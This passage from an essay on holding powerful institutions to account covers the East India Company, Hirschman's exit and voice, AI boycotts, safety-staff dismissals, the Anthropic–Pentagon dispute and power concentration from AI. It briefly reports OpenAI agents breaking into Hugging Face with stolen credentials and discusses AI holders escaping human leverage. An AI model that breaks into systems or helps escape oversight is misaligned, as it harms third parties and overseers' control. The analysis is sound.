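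Another explanation is that Parliament gained power over the Company when the Company needed money. The main Acts support this only in part:

| Year | The Company's position | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| 1767 | Expecting huge revenue from Bengal | Capped the dividend and took £400,000 a year |
| 1773 | Unable to pay its debts | Lent £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act |
| 1781 | Needed a new charter | Took £400,000 and a share of future surpluses |
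| 1784 | Short of money again | Created the Board of Control |
| 1813 | Charter about to expire | Ended the monopoly of trade with India, but not with China |
| 1833 | Charter about to expire | Ended its trade and left it as India's administrator |
| 1858 | Unable to prevent a vast rebellion | Transferred its territory and powers to the Crown |

Parliament imposed its most important controls over government in India in 1773 and 1784, when the Company was seeking financial help. In 1767, when the Company looked rich, Parliament took money from it but did not restrict its officials. Parliament also had leverage because the Company needed a charter. Each charter ran for a limited period, so Parliament could regularly change the terms, even when the Company was solvent.

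Many members of Parliament owned Company stock, and their holdings had mixed effects on their willingness to act against the Company. Robins argues that the stock's collapse after May 1769 created a powerful group of politicians who wanted revenge on the directors. But Burke, whose relatives lost heavily in the crash, defended the Company's independence for years afterwards. He bought stock himself in 1780, according to Bowen, and three years later he was leading the attack on the Company. He seems to have changed his mind because of what he learned on a parliamentary committee about Bengal.

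### What changed for people in India

The people whom the Company taxed had no vote in the General Court or in Parliament. A few could use the courts. In 1768 Harry Verelst, the governor of Bengal, had four Armenian merchants arrested and held for months without charge. Two of them sailed to London to sue him. By 1777 English courts had awarded three of the merchants a total of £9,700, and Verelst spent his last years in exile to escape his creditors. This was a heavier penalty than Parliament managed to impose on Clive or Hastings, but very few people in Bengal could afford a voyage to England and years of litigation.

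The Supreme Court in Calcutta was supposed to make such journeys unnecessary. In 1775 Nandakumar, a prominent Bengali official, accused Hastings of taking bribes. Soon afterwards the court tried him for an old forgery and had him hanged under English law. Historians still disagree about whether Hastings arranged the prosecution. Burke thought this one case would do more to deter Indians from complaining than many fair judgments could to encourage them.

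Poorer people could petition or rebel. In June 1782 peasants from Dinajpur, in northern Bengal, travelled to Calcutta to complain of violent collectors and taxes they could not pay. The Company dismissed their complaint as frivolous. The peasants began to refuse payment in November, and the Company's troops put down a full revolt early the next year.

Pitt's Act improved the conduct of British officials. Charles Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, raised their salaries and enforced the ban on private trade, but he excluded Indians from senior posts. In later work on Bengal, Marshall stresses how much continued from before British rule, including the Company's reliance on Indian bankers, landholders and junior officials, so changes made in London could take a long time to affect villages.

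Some of Parliament's measures did direct harm. British lenders claimed that the ruler of Arcot, in southern India, owed them enormous sums, and Burke believed that many of these debts were fraudulent. After the 1784 Act, the government accepted £2.8 million of the claims and had them paid from the region's revenues at £480,000 a year. The same Act declared conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but the Company took Mysore in 1799 and controlled most of the subcontinent by the 1850s, under the Board of Control's supervision.

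Under the Act of 1833, no Indian was to be barred from office because of religion, birthplace, descent or colour, but the Company appointed hardly any Indians to senior positions. The Act also guaranteed the shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year from Indian taxes, although the Company no longer traded.

In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied, and the rebellion spread across northern India. Parliament abolished Company rule the next year and gave its powers to a minister in London. Ministers now answered to Parliament for India, but Indians elected none of its members, and severe famines continued under the Crown. The Company's shareholders kept receiving dividends from Indian taxes until 1874.

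## Customers, staff and investors who leave

An AI company's customers can cancel, its employees can resign and its investors can sell, all without having to win a vote first. Peasants in Bengal had less choice, because they could not take their taxes to a different government. Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) why leaving sometimes improves an organisation and sometimes makes it worse.

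### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman began with an organisation whose performance slips, perhaps through carelessness. Its customers or members can respond with exit, which means leaving, or with voice, which means staying and demanding change. Exit is easy and impersonal, but managers can't tell from falling sales what they did wrong. People who use voice can explain the problem, but this takes time and effort and may achieve nothing.

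Exit works best when some customers react quickly and others slowly. The quick ones alert the managers, and the slow ones keep paying while the managers fix the problem. If everyone left at once, the company would fail before it could improve. Exit also fails when every competitor has the same fault, because each company replaces the unhappy customers it loses with those who leave its rivals. A customer who dislikes the race to build stronger AI has this problem, since all the leading laboratories are taking part in the race.

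When quality falls, the customers who care most about it tend to leave first, because the decline hurts them most and they will often pay more for something better. After a price rise, the first to leave are usually those who valued the product least. The customers who leave over quality are also the people who would have complained most effectively. When an American public school declines, the parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools, and the school loses those most likely to fight for improvements. Hirschman first noticed the pattern in Nigeria, where the railway's most demanding customers switched to lorries and public money covered its losses, so its service stayed bad.

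Hirschman concluded from this that a lazy monopolist may welcome a little competition, because it draws away the angriest customers, whom the company would otherwise have to deal with. He observed that some Latin American rulers had similarly encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 customers who each pay $100 a year, and 100 of them object to how it uses their data. The company will change its policy only if it loses at least 10% of its $100,000 revenue or if at least 80 customers keep complaining.

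| Situation | Critics who leave | Lost revenue | Critics who stay and complain | Does the company change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | $0 | 100 | Yes |
| A rival opens | 60 | $6,000 | 40 | No |
| A rival opens, but most critics wait | 15 | $1,500 | 85 | Yes |

The rival makes 60 critics better off and leaves everyone else with the old policy. If each critic's complaints cost the company $120 a year to handle, the 60 departures cost it $6,000 but save it $7,200, so it makes $1,200 more without them.

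In the last row, 45 of the 60 critics who would have left give the company another year. Hirschman called this kind of attachment "loyalty" and valued it because it keeps people in place long enough to complain. He still wanted exit to be possible. Managers can safely ignore a complaint from someone who can never leave, so voice is strongest when the people using it could leave but haven't yet.

### East Germany in 1989

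For most of East Germany's history, exit weakened voice, as the theory predicts. About 2.7 million people, including many who might have led an opposition, left for the West between 1949 and August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. The government later got rid of some critics by sending them west. In 1976 it stripped the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship while he was on tour in West Germany.

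In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans began to leave through it in large numbers. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* puts the exodus at 25,000 people a month that autumn, and 130,000 in November, after the Wall opened. Protests grew at the same time, and on 9 October the security forces let about 70,000 people march in Leipzig.

Hirschman (1993) revisited his theory and found a more complicated pattern than he had expected, in which private emigration and public protest together brought down the East German regime. The government could not hide the departures, so people at home learned how many others were unhappy. Some of those who wanted to stay became angry enough to demonstrate, and their chant of "we're staying here" alarmed the government more than a request to leave would have.

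*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) develops a theory of how departures affect collective protest. In earlier work, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim suggest that a moderate number of departures encourages protest, but that very many break up the circles of friends and colleagues who would have organised it.

East Germany was an unusual case, because its citizens could move to a richer state that shared their language and gave them citizenship on arrival. East Germany also had little reason to exist as a separate country without communism. Most people who leave an AI company go one at a time, but OpenAI came close to East Germany's position in November 2023, when most of its employees threatened to move together to Microsoft.

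### Customers who boycott an AI company

The largest consumer boycott of an AI company so far began early in 2026. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT, at first because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political committee that supports President Trump. The boycott grew much larger after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks hours after the government had blacklisted Anthropic. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from one day to the next. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

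By early March the organisers counted 1.5 million participants, though some of them had only signed a pledge or shared a post. OpenAI had just reported 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers. Even if all 1.5 million had been subscribers at $20 a month, and all had cancelled for good, the loss would have been:

1.5 million × $20 × 12 = $360 million a year

That is less than 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, and the true loss was surely much smaller. A jump in uninstalls over one weekend is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

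OpenAI nevertheless responded within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added contract language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott was only part of the pressure, because journalists, lawyers and OpenAI's own staff were also criticising the deal that week. In Hirschman's terms, exit mattered mostly because it amplified voice, which is roughly how boycotts tend to succeed. Brayden King, a sociologist who studied American boycotts from 1990 onwards, found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of press coverage and their reputation had already suffered.

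Individuals can change chatbots in minutes, although they may lose saved conversations and habits that suit one product. Changing is much harder for businesses, which have to test a new model, rewrite instructions and software, and get approval from security staff and lawyers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed business customers in 2025 and found that 11% had changed their AI supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Most of those who changed probably wanted a better model, since performance drove most decisions in the survey.

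### Investors who sell

When an investor sells a share, someone else buys it, and the company has as much money as before. Selling hurts the company only if it lowers the share price enough to make new capital more expensive, or to make shares less attractive as pay for staff. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that when ethical investors sell, the effect on a company's cost of capital is too small to change what the company does. They advise such investors to keep their shares and vote, but this is of little use at a company whose founders control the votes.

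There is little direct evidence of how investors react to AI safety incidents. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and Anthropic's have done so only since November, so neither company had a public share price at the time of most of the year's incidents. Older evidence comes from the shares of their partners and rivals. Alphabet fell by about 4% on 26 February 2024, days after Google suspended its Gemini model's generation of pictures of people because some were historically absurd. Two months later the company was worth more than $2 trillion for the first time. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% on the day OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then closed at a record the next Monday, after Microsoft offered Altman a job.

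Competition frightens investors far more. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17% of its value, about $589 billion, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently built a strong model cheaply. This makes sense if share prices reflect expected profits, in which case an accident that harms only outsiders may hardly move them.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was a costly decision taken on principle, but it evidently did not drive investors away either. They valued the company at $380 billion in a funding round two weeks before the blacklisting, and in November they bought its shares at about four times that valuation. The company's rapid growth explains most of the rise.

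### Staff who resign and staff whom OpenAI dismissed

Employees know much more than customers or investors, and a laboratory can't replace its best researchers quickly. Several who resigned in early 2026 explained why in public. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in February that it was hard to let values govern actions there. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to show advertisements beside private conversations. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal, and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation.

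None of these companies is known to have reversed a decision because one person resigned. The departures may have made later objections less likely, because the people most troubled by a policy were no longer there to argue. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. If some moved because they cared about safety, Anthropic gained and OpenAI lost employees who would press their company to be careful. The benefit to the public depends on which company ends up with the more powerful system.

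Staying also has risks. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but would not resign, because each believed things would get worse without them. He thought this was often an excuse for cowardice, but he also saw some value in it, since a dangerous government needs a few sensible people inside when a crisis comes. Safety researchers at AI companies make the same calculation, and the argument for staying is strongest where the possible harm is greatest.

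A company can also make departing staff keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares that employees had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them.

Managers can dismiss critics who don't leave on their own, and Hirschman counted expulsion among the tools managers use to limit voice. By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

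OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information, but it has not disclosed what the violations were. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter, and each gave a separate explanation online:

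- Korbak said that OpenAI had objected, orally and without details, to the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its technicians had not acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor. The letter said that he had removed sensitive details from what he shared, and he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

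They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without OpenAI's evidence. Both could be partly true, because a company may enforce a real rule mainly against people it finds inconvenient. The effect on the remaining staff depends less on who is right than on whether they know what Korbak did wrong. If they don't, they can't tell what they may safely say to an outside auditor, and some will say less, which makes abuses less likely to be discovered. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to give auditors less access.

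Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives took up their complaint. They wrote to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on models in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories were a minority of one chamber, and the letter did not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

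### The Pentagon as Anthropic's customer

An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only leave, but a government can leave and then use the law against the supplier. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, and for a time Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks. The two then fell out over the limits Anthropic wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

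On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop the limits. Officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military six months to replace them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation in March was narrower and covered contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

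The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and nobody elected Anthropic to set limits on the armed forces. A military also has good reason to worry about a supplier that might refuse to help during an operation. But the Pentagon could have met both concerns by buying from someone else, as it soon did. The designation went further by interfering with Anthropic's sales to other companies.

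Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results so far conflict:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| 27 August | The same court | She rules one designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Three judges uphold the other designation by 2 to 1 |
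| 13 October | The same appeals court | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The San Francisco judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao accepted that keeping Claude in military systems posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In its petition, Anthropic argues that this reading of the law gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

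The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In March Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The company's later growth suggests that it could bear the loss, but a smaller supplier with mostly military customers might have had to give in. The courts gave Anthropic some protection, but the first final ruling came six months after the blacklisting, when the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude. Anthropic's refusal to sell on the Pentagon's terms was also a kind of exit, but the Pentagon got what it wanted from other companies.

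### Leaving a state

Citizens, investors and allies can leave a state too. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) extends Hirschman's theory to governments. Owners of movable wealth have long had an advantage in using the threat to leave. Montesquieu saw in the eighteenth century that princes had a reason not to seize merchants' money because the merchants could send it abroad.

Investors can still frighten a government quickly. Britain's prime minister Liz Truss announced her resignation in October 2022, 27 days after unfunded tax cuts set off a sell-off of government bonds. In April 2025 Trump suspended most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, as investors sold American bonds. But these investors were protecting their own money, and they would have no similar reason to sell if a government used AI to watch dissidents and kept paying its debts. Investors can also move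 their money to escape a good policy, such as a fair tax on them.

Emigration is slower and often removes the opposition. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left Russia. The Russian government counted about 100,000 technology workers among them, roughly a tenth of the industry. The war continued, with fewer critics at home. Emigration might hurt a state more if it depends on a few hundred AI researchers, but that state could also forbid them to leave, as East Germany did with its citizens.

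Allied governments can change suppliers, and some have begun to. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative after the United States imposed sanctions on its officials. In January 2026 France told its civil servants to move from American video-call services to a French one by 2027. Office software is easier to replace than frontier AI. The main alternatives to American frontier models are Chinese ones, which many allies trust even less, and European ones, which are less capable. An ally that gives up the best model may also weaken its own defences.

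### Harm to people who are not customers

Customers can escape a bad product by leaving, but much of the harm from powerful AI would reach people who never bought it. Hirschman recognised that some exits are incomplete because people are still affected by what they left. Parents can take a child out of a bad public school, but they still live among the people it educates.

Chan reports, for example, that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. Hugging Face could not have prevented this by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription. Similarly, someone whose landlord uses AI to reject tenants can't cancel the service, because the landlord is the customer.

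A boycott helps such people only if enough customers join to change the company's conduct. Each customer bears the full burden of switching but gets a tiny share of any benefit, so most have little selfish reason to take part. Many join out of conscience, but the QuitGPT figures suggest that only a small minority of customers act on it. The people at greatest risk may not be customers. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models, Anthropic's departure did not protect the people the military might watch or target.

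## AI holders that no longer need revenue or workers

People who leave an institution, or threaten to, can hurt it only if it needs something from them. According to an old argument in political economy, rulers answer to the people whose money, labour or obedience they need. If that is right, an AI holder whose systems earned its income and did its work would have little reason to answer to anyone, whatever its constitution or charter required.

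### Rulers and taxpayers who can leave

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, draw on the rise of parliaments in western Europe to model a government that needs revenue and citizens who would rather not pay. Owners may hide or move their wealth when a ruler tries to seize it, so the ruler can often raise more by bargaining. The ruler adopts policies that citizens prefer, and they pay more willingly in return.

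The central relation in Bates and Lien's model is that people get a better bargain when they can move their assets more easily. Citizens differ a lot in how easily they can do this. Bates and Lien therefore see the model as explaining the limits of democracy as well as its origins, because a need for revenue gives only some parts of the private sector control over policy.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turn Hirschman's theory into a game and use it to make the same argument more exact. A ruler has raised a tax from a low rate, t, to a high rate, T. A taxpayer earns Y a year and could keep E a year after tax by moving the assets elsewhere. Let d be the value to the ruler today of one unit of income a year from now. The taxpayer has a credible threat to leave when

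E > (1 − T) × Y

If that holds, and protesting is not too costly, the ruler will return to the low rate when

d ≥ 1 − t/T

The second condition compares the revenue from one year of high tax, after which the taxpayer leaves, with the revenue from low tax every year from now on. Suppose a merchant and a landowner each earn 100 a year, the low rate is 20% and the high rate is 50%. Both keep 50 under the high rate. The merchant could keep 60 by moving to another port, but the landowner cannot move the land. If d is 0.9, the high tax would bring the ruler 50 from the merchant once, while the low tax is worth 20 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 200. The ruler therefore restores the low rate for the merchant but still takes 50 from the landowner.

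Suppose the ruler expects machines to take over the merchant's trade after two years. Two years of low tax are worth only 20 + 18, or 38. A ruler who has to pick one permanent rate will take the 50 and let the merchant leave. The merchant loses leverage while the trade is still worth something, so people could lose their leverage over an AI holder before it has replaced them.

Being able to leave is also not enough. Clark and colleagues call a government autonomous if it values what it takes from citizens at least as much as their continued support. Such a government ignores citizens' complaints even when they can leave. A programmer with job offers abroad can credibly threaten to go, but the threat has no effect on a government that no longer needs programmers.

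A government that depends on some people may still mistreat the rest. Clark and colleagues note that Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 preyed on most of the population while being responsive to industries that used sophisticated technology. An AI holder that still needed a few chip engineers might treat only those engineers well.

Boucoyannis (2015) raises a serious historical objection to this account. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* argues that the English Parliament grew out of a strong Crown rather than bargains with weak kings. The Crown ordered nobles to attend and towns to send representatives with full power to commit their towns. It also taxed the most powerful people effectively, which gave them a reason to organise and limit it. Where rulers could not tax the nobility, representative assemblies withered.

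This weakens the claim that a ruler's need for money creates representative institutions. It weakens less the claim that this need helps sustain them, because Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may matter once a parliament exists. It also suggests a different worry about AI, that if a state became unable to tax the owners of its AI companies, the country's most powerful people would have little reason to care how its legislature worked.

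### What happened in oil states

A government that sells oil can pay its bills without taxing many people, so oil states are a reasonable test of the argument. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil and mineral wealth tended to make states less democratic. Ross tested three possible explanations:

- Governments use oil money to keep taxes low and spend on patronage, so people demand less accountability.
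- They spend more on internal security.
- Growth based on oil does not bring the social changes that usually help democracy.

The case studies that Ross cites mostly fit the first explanation. Kuwait's and Qatar's rulers became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to more pressure for representation in the 1980s. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes had led people in the Middle East to demand accountability. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but the revolts did not turn into pressure for democracy.

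Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the general finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that earlier studies might have missed lasting differences between countries with oil and other countries, and that those differences could explain their politics. So they tracked how each country changed over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found the predicted negative pattern in only eight. Nineteen showed the opposite pattern, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

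Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. The data from most of those two centuries provide very little evidence about oil. No country produced $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, before 1918. Only four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

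The table shows the yearly chance of a transition to democracy, with countries divided by how much oil they produced per person.

| Period | Under $100 | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

If the later rates applied every year, a dictatorship with little or no oil in 1981 would have had about a 56% chance of becoming democratic by the end of 2002. The chance would have been 29% for one that produced over $100 worth of oil per person and 15% for one that produced over $500 worth.

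Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo compared oil states with their own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratized faster and further. This is a good criticism, because the question is how those states would have developed without oil.

The estimated effect is fairly small, though, and depends heavily on the year chosen as the turning point. In one version of the model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that government control of oil money caused the change. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the resource curse may exist only in certain periods or places, and note that the United States and Canada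 stayed democratic through their resource booms.

Since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely than other dictatorships to become democracies. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships, and Andersen and Ross cite studies that find no average effect on democracies. Wiens and colleagues (2014) argue that resource revenue need not subvert democracy once citizens have firmly established institutions for punishing their leaders. In the formal model in Wiens's *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (2013), leaders who faced few limits before a windfall have little incentive to accept them afterwards.

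This implies that limits on an AI holder should be in place before it becomes rich enough to ignore them. It also matters who receives the money. Oil had no visible effect on transitions while foreign companies took most of the profits, which is a reason for caution about giving AI profits to an unaccountable government. But those studies did not measure whether anyone could hold the oil companies to account, so they don't support leaving the profits with AI companies.

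### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the oil argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025. States and companies currently have selfish reasons to invest in people, because educated, healthy workers produce more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine argue that once AI can do the work more cheaply, powerful actors will earn their income from AI and lose those reasons. They expect companies first to stop hiring junior staff and then to replace increasingly senior employees, a process they call pyramid replacement.

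Drago and Laine do not think this outcome is inevitable, and they treat Norway as a country whose institutions were strong enough to handle oil wealth. They want to use technical defences to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to centralise control of AI. They also want to spread AI that makes ordinary people more productive, and to strengthen democratic institutions while people still have economic power.

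*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human participation to function. A government, for example, needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI could gradually replace all three, because companies and states that keep using slower, more expensive people would fall behind their competitors.

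Kulveit and colleagues also think that losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in the others. Voters might normally use the state to correct the economy, but companies made rich by AI could spend more on lobbying, and AI could produce much of what voters read. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. Drago and Laine describe an AI holder who keeps power and neglects everyone else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the holder may eventually lose control too.

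### Objections to the AI arguments

Retired people are an awkward case for both arguments. They supply little labour, but in the United States Social Security pensions and related benefits make up about a fifth of federal spending, and politicians are afraid to cut them. Retired people evidently get this power from their votes rather than their work. The usual reply is that votes have this effect only while officials and soldiers respect election results, and that a government with powerful AI may rely on those people much less. That is fair, but it means the danger is the loss of people who could refuse an order, rather than unemployment.

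Another objection applies mainly to gradual disempowerment. If AI systems do what their users want, people who are losing influence could ask them for warnings and advice, then act on it together. This would help where most people had good AI and working institutions, but much less against a single holder of decisive AI capability, whose own systems would advise it on how to keep its advantage.

People may also stay useful for longer than either argument assumes. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models the extreme case, an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same job, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero. Some people keep working and may be well paid, but growth no longer depends on them. The model gives no date for this and assumes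 that computing power keeps expanding.

The American government got about half its revenue from individual income taxes in the 2024 fiscal year and another third from payroll taxes. If wages became a tiny share of income, as in Restrepo's result, it would have to tax the owners of AI and computers instead. Bates and Lien's reasoning implies that it would then defer to those owners to the extent that they could move their assets. A finished data centre is nearly as immobile as the landowner's field, but a company can easily build the next one in another country.

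### What OpenAI and Anthropic still need

Today's leading AI companies are far from financially independent. Anthropic has promised to pay roughly $900 billion, mostly for computing. Its cash in October and the expected proceeds of its November share sales come to about $248 billion, a little over a quarter of that amount. Customers and investors will have to supply most of the rest.

OpenAI depends on future income even more. Its computing contracts are worth up to $730 billion, about 56 times its 2025 revenue. The funding it announced in March 2026 would cover only a sixth of them. OpenAI has also been losing money. In the first half of 2025 it had about $4.3 billion in revenue but used up about $2.5 billion of cash.

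Both companies also need staff, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023 when nearly all the employees threatened to leave. So for now, AI holders cannot do without outsiders.

But this dependence gives the public less power than one would expect from the totals. Most of the money comes from customers who want better models and investors who want growth. Once a company has the money in the bank, it also has less need to please the people who supplied it. Anthropic's $248 billion would cover about three and a half years of bills at the coming year's rate of about $71 billion, even without any sales. Parliament could impose its terms on the East India Company in 1773 because the Company needed a loan, and a company with several years of cash is harder to pressure.

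### What a stronger AI holder would still need

Even if an AI holder needed no customers, investors or office staff, its system would still run on physical equipment in a country with laws. The table lists the main things the holder would need from others.

| Need | Who controls it today | How long their leverage might last |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells | Several years, until the holder can build its own supply chain |
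| Electricity | Power companies, grid operators and gas suppliers | Until the holder has its own power stations and fuel |
| Land and permits | Local and national governments | Mostly until construction ends |
| Legal recognition | Courts, company registries, banks and foreign states | As long as somebody enforces their decisions |
| Physical security | Police and armed forces | Until machines can do their work |

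Chips look like the strongest source of leverage because they are hard to make. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there only in late 2024, even with experienced engineers and established suppliers. A holder with far better AI might do this faster, but it would still have to build factories and machines.

A holder cut off from new chips could still use its old ones. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips over 54 days, faults in the processors and their memory caused 220 interruptions. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. At that rate, about half would still work after seven years, though older chips may fail more often. A chip embargo would therefore hurt a holder that had to keep up with rivals much more than one whose rivals were already far behind.

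Some foreign governments also have leverage through their control over chip production, even though their citizens cannot vote in the AI holders' country. The international project that Forethought proposes would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and South Korea, which makes much of the specialised memory for AI chips. Taiwan is not among the nine founders. Any country that controls an essential input could refuse to supply it, but it would lose sales and possibly access to the AI.

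Cutting off electricity works much faster. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as 800,000 American homes, and a grid operator could disconnect it in minutes. Companies can partly bypass the grid. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI installed gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis and ran them for months before the county granted a permit, though it still needed a pipeline for the gas. The episode also shows that permit requirements can be a weak restraint when officials let a project start without a permit.

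A company also relies on outsiders for its legal existence. Its shares, contracts and bank accounts have value because courts will enforce them, and a court can order the company to hand over its property. A very capable AI system could help the company win more cases, but it would not change who enforces the judgments. The leverage outsiders have through the courts therefore depends on the police, and ultimately on the armed forces.

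A company has no army, so it would depend on a state for protection, and that state could also send officers to shut down its data centres. A government that held the AI would command those officers itself, but they might still restrain it by refusing orders, as East German security forces in effect did when they let the marchers pass in Leipzig. This check lasts until machines can replace enough soldiers and police, and nobody has a reliable estimate of when that will be.

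## Treaties, consensus rules and vetoes

People affected by another country's AI cannot vote out that country's government or switch off its data centres, but their own governments can try to bind that country by treaty. States could create an international body to supervise the governments and companies that hold AI, or one that builds and holds the AI itself.

### Supervising AI or owning it

The usual model for a supervisor is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check what governments declare about their nuclear material. Its board can report a violator to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, but each state keeps control of its own sites. An AI supervisor would likewise leave the system under the control of the holder it was inspecting.

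A body that held the AI itself would have direct control, so others would need a way to hold that body to account. It would answer mainly to its member governments, through three sets of rules:

- **Budget.** Members can withhold their contributions, but this threat fades once the body earns its own income.
- **Appointments.** Members can influence the body most directly if they choose and dismiss its head. The IAEA's board appoints a director general for four years, with the approval of the full membership.
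- **Voting.** These rules settle how many members must agree before they can refuse money, dismiss the head or change what the AI does.

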